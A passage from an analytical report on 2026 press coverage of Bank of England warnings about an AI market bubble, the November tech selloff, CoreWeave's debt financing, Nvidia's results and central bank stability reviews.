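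Other outlets emphasized different parts of the same letter. In the Press Association report *AI could cause global economic downturn, Bank of England governor warns*, Lynch (2026) wrote that a correction could spread around the world "if the AI bubble bursts". Fitzgerald (2026), in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, emphasized the technology and quoted Bailey's point that its risks "will not respect national borders". TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability* mentioned both concentrated investment and the security of AI models in its headline. The angles varied about as much in August as in November.

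A month later, journalists had a new essay and a new interview from Bailey to report. The Bank published the essay, on whether society should keep the ability to intervene in AI systems, on 30 September. The BBC broadcast the interview the next day. When Mitchell Labiak and Faisal Islam raised the possibility of an AI bubble bursting, Bailey replied that "some correction of asset prices" was possible, as Dina reported.

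Outlets in several countries soon reported the interview. *BOE เตือนความเสี่ยงตลาดเงิน เมื่อเอไอปรับฐานรอบใหม่ ‘ไม่ใช่ทุกคนจะเป็นผู้ชนะ’* (2026), in the Thai business daily bangkokbiznews, told investors to prepare for volatility. The Chinese site 金融界 reported the warning the same day. On 2 October, The Business Index's *Bank of England Boss Warns AI Markets Have Priced Every Company* (2026) argued that how companies were paying for the boom mattered more than whether AI worked. On 7 October, the Russian technology site ServerNews relayed a Computer Weekly article in which Bailey said that AI's benefits might be smaller and slower to arrive than markets expected.

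| Date | Report | Subject of the headline |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Lyon, City AM | More testing of AI models |
| 30 September | Ingham | Risks from the most advanced models |
| 1 October | Dina | Market shocks from the AI boom |
| 1 October | The News International | "Severe" market shocks |
| 1 October | bangkokbiznews | A correction in AI assets |
| 1 October | 金融界 | Market shocks if prices fall after the boom |
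| 2 October | The Business Index | AI companies all priced to win |
| 7 October | ServerNews | No quick economic benefit from AI |

Five of these eight headlines were about markets, so journalists found that part of Bailey's message newsworthy even without a selloff. The warning also seems to have been at least as prominent as in November, since a national broadcaster carried it first and outlets in several countries repeated it within a day.

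Headlines were, if anything, more alarming before the selloff. Bailey told the BBC to expect "some shocks", which The News International turned into "severe market shocks". In August, the Press Association had warned of a global downturn and Scottish Financial News of a global market crash. The November headlines mentioned valuation risks, risks to stability and returns that might disappoint. Bailey's language probably explains much of the difference, because the August letter described how losses could spread through the financial system and the reported parts of the Zurich lecture did not.

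Debt also received more attention before the selloff than after it. Dina, Ingham and The Business Index all reported the Bank's estimate of $450 billion in AI-related borrowing, which the Bank had just released. It released no similar figure alongside the Zurich speech. Reporters seem to have written about debt when the Bank gave them a figure for it, rather than when lenders became nervous.

The selloff may have affected which topic City AM led with. On 30 September, it led with AI testing, although the Bank's debt estimate came out the same day. In Zurich, Bailey again discussed testing, along with cyberattacks and the UK economy, but City AM led with valuations. Readers had watched their shares fall that week, which may explain the change. The change of reporter may also explain it, because Ali Lyon wrote the September article and Alencar wrote those of August and November.

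The October coverage is a weak control. In October, Bailey was answering a direct question about a bubble on national television, and the Bank's other publications that week gave reporters material they lacked in November. In Zurich, he was giving an evening lecture on another subject. With only eight articles in one group and five in the other, one editor's decision can change the pattern. Several of the 1 October articles also retell the same BBC interview, so they are not independent. The comparison shows no dramatic change in how the press treated Bailey, but it could easily miss a small one.

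### Few responses to the speech itself

Named reactions to the speech are hard to find. The two EconoTimes reports quote only Bailey and mention nobody who agreed or disagreed with him. Alencar writes of "growing alarm" about the profits that investors expect from technology companies, but does not attribute it to anyone who had heard or read the speech.

Some comments from the same day could be mistaken for reactions to the speech. The trading company IG said that pressure on Nvidia could spread to other AI shares, but EconoTimes published that warning at 13:20 GMT, four hours before Bailey's text came out. Jim Cramer, a presenter on the US business channel CNBC, argued that slower growth in data centres could favour Amazon, but he was commenting on the consequences of the election.

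The lack of replies does not mean that people dismissed the speech. Bailey did not announce a rule or, in the reported passages, criticise any current AI company, so nobody had a pressing reason to answer him. A lecture on central bank independence also attracts a smaller audience than a television interview. Anyone who disagreed with him about AI valuations had already had 13 months to say so.

### Share prices after the speech

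The Bank released the text at 12:25 in New York, with more than three and a half hours of trading left. London's stock market had closed almost an hour earlier, so any immediate effect would have to appear in US prices. UK share prices could not reflect the speech until Tuesday morning, when they would also reflect overnight events.

The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq composite indices were each up by more than 2% when City AM published its article at 13:19 New York time, 54 minutes after the text of the speech came out. US shares had therefore not plunged and wiped out the day's gains, but the speech may still have affected prices. The indices might have been up by slightly more at 12:25 and then slipped, or they might have kept rising.

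Nvidia's 5% fall was probably not a response to Bailey. Alencar attributed it to news about the company, and IG was already discussing the pressure on Nvidia before US markets opened.

Even minute-by-minute prices might not settle the matter, because markets were so volatile that week. The VIX, an annualised percentage, closed at 28.18 on 5 November. Dividing it by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year, gives a typical daily move of about 1.8%. Dividing that by the square root of 13, the number of half-hours in a trading day, gives a typical half-hourly move of about 0.5%.

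The S&P 500 would therefore be expected to move by roughly half a percent in any half-hour, with or without a speech. The Nasdaq 100 was worth about $36.5 trillion after the fall of 5 November, so a half-percent move would change its value by about $180 billion. Bailey's speech could have caused investors to lose $100 billion, and no one would have been able to distinguish that loss from ordinary trading.

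The speech also gave investors little reason to react. Nearly all of Bailey's arguments had been public for weeks or months, so share prices should already have reflected them. There is no evidence that the speech moved the market.

### More credible, too late or simply familiar

A reader who had just lost money on AI shares might well have found Bailey more convincing on 9 November than in October. City AM put the losses next to the warning, which encouraged this reaction. But how much a fall in prices should change anyone's mind depends on what caused the fall.

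Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that AI shares are overvalued. Suppose a fall like that of 5 November has a 30% chance in a given month if they are, and a 15% chance if they are not. After seeing the fall, the reader should put the chance of overvaluation at 30 ÷ (30 + 15), or 67%. If an election result can cause such a fall whether or not shares are overvalued, the two chances might instead be 25% and 20%, and the reader's estimate should rise only to 56%.

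The slower decline in October began before the election, so it supports Bailey's warning better, although doubts about AI were not its only possible cause. City AM cited only the previous week's losses, the part of the decline that the election explains best.

A fall in prices also makes the warning less urgent because it reduces any overvaluation. If the Nasdaq Composite was 12% too expensive at its October record, hardly any of that excess was left by the close on 5 November. Bailey could have been right about prices in September and still too pessimistic about prices in November. His speech can't be used to check this because he didn't estimate how overvalued stocks were.

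The charge that Bailey spoke too late is weaker, because he had warned of a correction before the selloff. Five days before the Nasdaq Composite reached its record, he told the BBC to expect some correction. That timing was partly luck, because he had been saying similar things for a year and never gave a date. Anyone who first heard of his concerns four days after the crash in chip shares might naturally think he was late, but none of the five reports makes that charge. City AM called the speech his "latest AI alert" and said that he had repeated an earlier warning.

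The best explanation for the coverage is that the speech's points about AI were already familiar. The phrase about every company being "priced to be a winner" was five months old. Bailey had used the example of Netscape on the BBC, although there he remembered the browser company as an early leader in internet search. Even the argument that returns could arrive late, which might seem new in the Zurich speech, had appeared in ServerNews on 7 October. Editors looking for something new had good reason to prefer his remarks about the UK economy, as Investment Week and one of the EconoTimes reports did. Familiarity could also explain why there were few reactions, but it may be that few people noticed the lecture.

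Bailey's least familiar argument was that a loss of public trust in AI could reduce share prices. It was also the argument most obviously relevant to the selloff, which began with voters rejecting data centres. EconoTimes put it in the first sentence of its second report but did not mention the selloff. City AM's account of the speech discussed the selloff at length but focused on Bailey's arguments about late returns and overpriced companies, which he had been making before shares fell.

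The selloff may have influenced whether the speech was covered at all. In a quieter week, City AM might have given a lecture on central bank independence only a few lines, or ignored it. A comparison of these articles cannot detect such an effect, because they show only how reporters wrote about the speech once they had decided to cover it.

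## Markets and AI lending from 10 November to early December 2026

US technology shares were still below their 4 November level a month later, and had fallen again on doubts about OpenAI's revenue. AI companies could still borrow, but the terms depended heavily on whose income backed the loan. CoreWeave raised $4.35 billion at a moderate rate by pledging chips and a contract with Meta, while its ordinary bonds yielded about 18%.

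### Share prices up to 4 December

| Close on | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | Nasdaq 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November | 7,689 | 25,737 | 28,500–28,800 (estimate) |
| 5 November | 7,354 | 24,315 | 26,700–27,000 (estimate) |
| 1 December | 7,404 | 24,800 | 27,524 |
| 4 December | 7,297 | 24,186 | 26,887 |
| Change since 4 November | −5.1% | −6.0% | −6% to −7% |

The Nasdaq 100 had not recovered its loss by 4 December. Its level that day, reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026), was about the same as after the fall of 5 November. The index was still in a correction, 14% below its October peak of 31,361.

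The early November figures for the Nasdaq 100 are estimates. EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026) gives a close of 27,065 on 30 November, which implies that the index ended October at about 28,200 or slightly higher. The estimates assume that it then rose about 1% by 4 November, as the Composite did, before falling 6.4% the next day.

Companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value in the week of 16–20 November, Dow Jones reported. That exceeds the published estimates for 5 November. The Nasdaq 100 then gained more than 6% on 23 November. On 1 December it closed above its 21-day average for the first time in a month and a half, according to trend.at's *US-Börsen* (2026).

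Some of these swings had little to do with the election or AI debt. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after a personal scandal that also raised national security questions, and later returned to the job. Nvidia's shares slid for a week (Wheatley 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). Because Nvidia has a large weight in all three indices, their levels after mid-November don't reliably show what investors thought about limits on data centres.

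The yield on ten-year US government bonds also rose, from 4.84% on 5 November to 5.08% on 2 December, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates the following week, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

The fall on 4 December was more clearly connected to AI profits. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged since the end of September, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks*. The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) adds that this was nearly 20% below OpenAI's target.

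CoreWeave fell 12.2% that day, Nebius 11.5% and Oracle 9.5%. AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia each lost about 8% and Micron lost 4.5%, though neither Kiplinger nor The Brussels Times gives a level for the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index. On 5 November, AMD had fallen much further than CoreWeave. The reversal makes sense if investors worried mainly about slower construction in November and about customers' ability to pay in December. However, this compares only two days, and Nvidia had also delayed a quarterly filing.

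### CoreWeave's secured loan and unsecured bonds

CoreWeave completed its $4.35 billion, six-year loan by 4 December. Investors placed orders for more than $10 billion, which allowed its banks to cut the interest rate by 25 basis points during the sale, to 3 percentage points above the benchmark rate (金融界, *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价*, 2026). Lenders paid $98.75 for every $100 CoreWeave will owe.

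The borrower is a special-purpose entity rather than CoreWeave itself. According to Faisal (2026), in *CoreWeave Lines Up a $4.5 Billion Meta-Backed Loan at 7%*, it will draw the money in stages to buy Nvidia GPUs for a data centre in Dalton, Georgia, where they will run Meta's workloads. Early pricing talk implied a yield of 7% to 7.5%. The fully drawn loan would cost about $315 million a year at 7.25%, compared with about $780 million at the 18% that Faisal gives for CoreWeave's own bonds.

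Four weeks earlier, sources had told Reuters that some lenders were refusing AI deals even when a leading technology company backed them. The demand for this loan shows that not all lenders were so reluctant. Georgia was also one of the states where the election result had worried investors, but that did not deter these lenders.

Meta's contract to buy computing power does not guarantee that the lenders will be repaid. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of the company's filed contracts, notes that a customer's duty to pay depends on CoreWeave delivering the service. If the Georgia site opened late, Meta might not have to pay on schedule, and the lenders would have to rely more on the chips.

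Secured loans can also make CoreWeave's other debt riskier. Each one gives a new group of lenders first claim on some chips and on the income from a customer, which leaves less for holders of ordinary bonds if the company fails. Shareholders come after both, as *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (Ehsan, 2026) also points out. The bonds yielded about 15% in mid-October and 18% by late November, although government bond yields fell slightly over those weeks. Investors were therefore demanding a higher return for the risk of lending to CoreWeave in particular.

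CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, told analysts on 10 November that "at current yields" the company did not intend to issue more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027. That supports the early November fear that neoclouds would no longer be able to afford ordinary borrowing.

There is less evidence on other borrowers. Bids for ING's $500 million package of data-centre loans were due by 19 November, but no buyer or price had been reported by early December. The reported prices for Oracle's Michigan bonds and the Project Jupiter loans date from October, so they cannot show how Oracle's lenders reacted to the election or to OpenAI's revenue. That revenue matters to Oracle because its data-centre deal with OpenAI is worth $300 billion, equal to six years of OpenAI's sales at the November rate.

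Fry (2026) warned in *Get Ahead of AI's Latest Bottleneck* that reluctant lenders would delay data centres, which would reduce orders for chips, power equipment and construction. The results CoreWeave and Nvidia published in November showed little sign of this.

### Results from CoreWeave and Nvidia

CoreWeave's revenue for the quarter to September was $3.66 billion, 168% more than a year earlier (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). The company raised its 2026 revenue forecast to between $13 billion and $13.3 billion, and its contracted future revenue grew from $104 billion to $132.5 billion in three months. Wheatley (2026) reported in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* that the results halted the slide in its share price.

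But CoreWeave's operating income was only $207 million, while its interest expense was $846 million, up from $640 million the previous quarter. Operating income is calculated after deducting depreciation on the chips, which uses no cash, so the company had more cash to pay its lenders than this comparison suggests. Still, it lost $709 million in the quarter and owed about $46.9 billion at the end of it.

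Customers have begun to fill part of the gap. They paid CoreWeave $2.1 billion in advance during the quarter, more than its operating cash flow, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). If CoreWeave counts advances as operating cash, as companies usually do, its operations would have used cash without them. CoreWeave expected another $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months.

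Early payment is reassuring about demand, because a customer who pays early wants the computing power and has the money. It is less reassuring about CoreWeave's finances, because the company will not be paid again when it supplies the computing power and will need other money to cover its costs then.

Nvidia reported its results on 17 November. Its revenue in the quarter to 25 October was $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, and its net income was $65.3 billion. It forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, above the $125.1 billion analysts expected, and raised its growth forecast for the following financial year from 70% to 75%.

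The sales came before the election, so only the forecasts bear on what happened afterwards. The $130 billion forecast is less impressive than it looks because it covers a quarter with an extra week, as secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes. Revenue per week would grow by about 4% from the third quarter, after growing by 20% in that quarter. Nvidia also expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from about 75% to 71–72%. Nvidia's managers therefore saw no collapse in orders, but growth may have begun to slow.

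Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the quarter. AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. This faster-growing group includes the neoclouds, so Nvidia has become more exposed to customers who need loans. Nvidia's commitments to buy from its own suppliers also rose, from $279 billion to $390 billion, and it could owe much of that money even if its customers ordered less.

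Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta were not due to report again until the new year, so their spending plans after the election remain largely unknown. There is also no evidence that the vote caused a company to cancel or move a particular data centre. A week after the election, CoreWeave raised its forecast for 2026 capital expenditure to between $37 billion and $39 billion, but with less than two months of the year left, most of that spending was already done or committed. Any effect of new state policies would be more likely to appear in its plans for 2027.

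### Minevich's case against circular deals

The day after Nvidia's results, Minevich (2026) argued in the Fortune commentary *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* that the era of unlimited AI spending was over. He saw the boom's financing, rather than the technology, as the main threat. Nvidia had lost nearly $2 trillion in market value since early October, and CoreWeave's bonds were priced for distress even though Nvidia had agreed to buy its unsold capacity through 2032.

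His central concern was circular deals, in which suppliers fund their own customers. Chipmakers invest in neoclouds, and cloud providers invest in AI developers that promise to spend billions on cloud services. Lenders then finance data centres based on those promises. Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on an Ohio campus for OpenAI, one of its customers.

A supplier can look healthier than it is when it invests in its own customer. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chips cost $2.5 billion to make, so the chipmaker reports a profit of $7.5 billion. But the $10 billion it received was its own money, and it has $2.5 billion less cash than before the deal. The shares may be worth more than $10 billion if the developer succeeds, but if it fails, the chipmaker has to write them off,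 and its $7.5 billion profit becomes a $2.5 billion loss.

The failure would also end the developer's future orders, so the chipmaker would lose both its investment and a customer. A bank that had lent against the developer's contracts would suffer too. This is what Minevich means by "one default travels fast".

Some of his evidence is weaker. He cites a fall in worldwide AI funding from $239.1 billion in the first quarter to $103.3 billion in the third, but a few very large deals can dominate such totals. He also cites a nearly 63% chance that CoreWeave will default within five years, but that figure probably comes from market prices, which tend to overstate the chance of default.

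His borrowing figures also don't show that debt issuance was declining. Morgan Stanley projected nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt for 2026, and borrowers had issued $236 billion of it by the end of May. That is about $47 billion a month through May and a projected $48 billion a month for the rest of the year.

Like the Federal Reserve, Minevich compares the boom with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. According to Fry, bondholders recovered just over 20 cents on the dollar after the telecommunications companies WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt. Minevich thinks the current strain "falls short of a debt crisis" and expects a wave of distressed projects between 2028 and 2031, mainly among those without cheap power or reliable customers.

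Nvidia's results, published before his article, are the best available evidence against his argument. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive at the time, said that "our momentum is real". More than half of Nvidia's revenue came from hyperscalers, which have large incomes, so circular deals with struggling start-ups cannot explain most of its sales. The maximum payment on the Ohio guarantee equals about five months of Nvidia's profit at the latest rate.

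The reply has limits. Part of hyperscalers' demand is also circular, because they buy some of their chips to serve AI developers they have invested in. If OpenAI could not pay its rent in Ohio, it would probably also be buying fewer chips, so Nvidia's profit would be falling just when the guarantee came due.

OpenAI's stalled revenue strengthened Minevich's argument two weeks later. Luke Lango, a technology analyst, called it arguably the worst news since the selloff began, because the case for AI shares had assumed exponential growth in demand. But he thought customers were probably moving to other developers rather than giving up on AI, since Anthropic's revenue was still growing well. Anthropic's shares rose 4.1% that day. Such a shift would hurt Nvidia less than lenders whose data centre depends on OpenAI's rent, because Nvidia can sell chips to whichever developer is growing, while the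 data centre would need a new tenant.

### Central banks on the November fall

In its *Financial Stability Report* on 26 November, the Bank of England found that some existing weaknesses had amplified the market swings, but that the effects on other markets were limited and the UK financial system had been resilient. Dow Jones reported that some hedge funds had added to the swings by selling holdings to reduce their borrowing. The Bank warned that a more severe shock could lead investors to sell government bonds too.

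The Bank also considered share prices high by some measures even after the fall. This was consistent with Bailey's warning in Zurich, but the FPC's concern predated the selloff. On election day, before the votes were counted, Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) had described the committee's worries about AI, private credit and linked shocks.

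The committee kept its 13% capital benchmark for major UK banks and planned to lower some minimum requirements, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). Those plans followed a longer review of bank capital, and the FPC evidently did not think the events of November were a reason to abandon them.

The ECB mentioned "recent volatility" in its November review. It judged that euro area banks had no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets, but could lose money through their close links with investment funds and other non-bank lenders. The Bank of England expects AI companies to need even more finance in 2027, including from private credit, which would strengthen those links.
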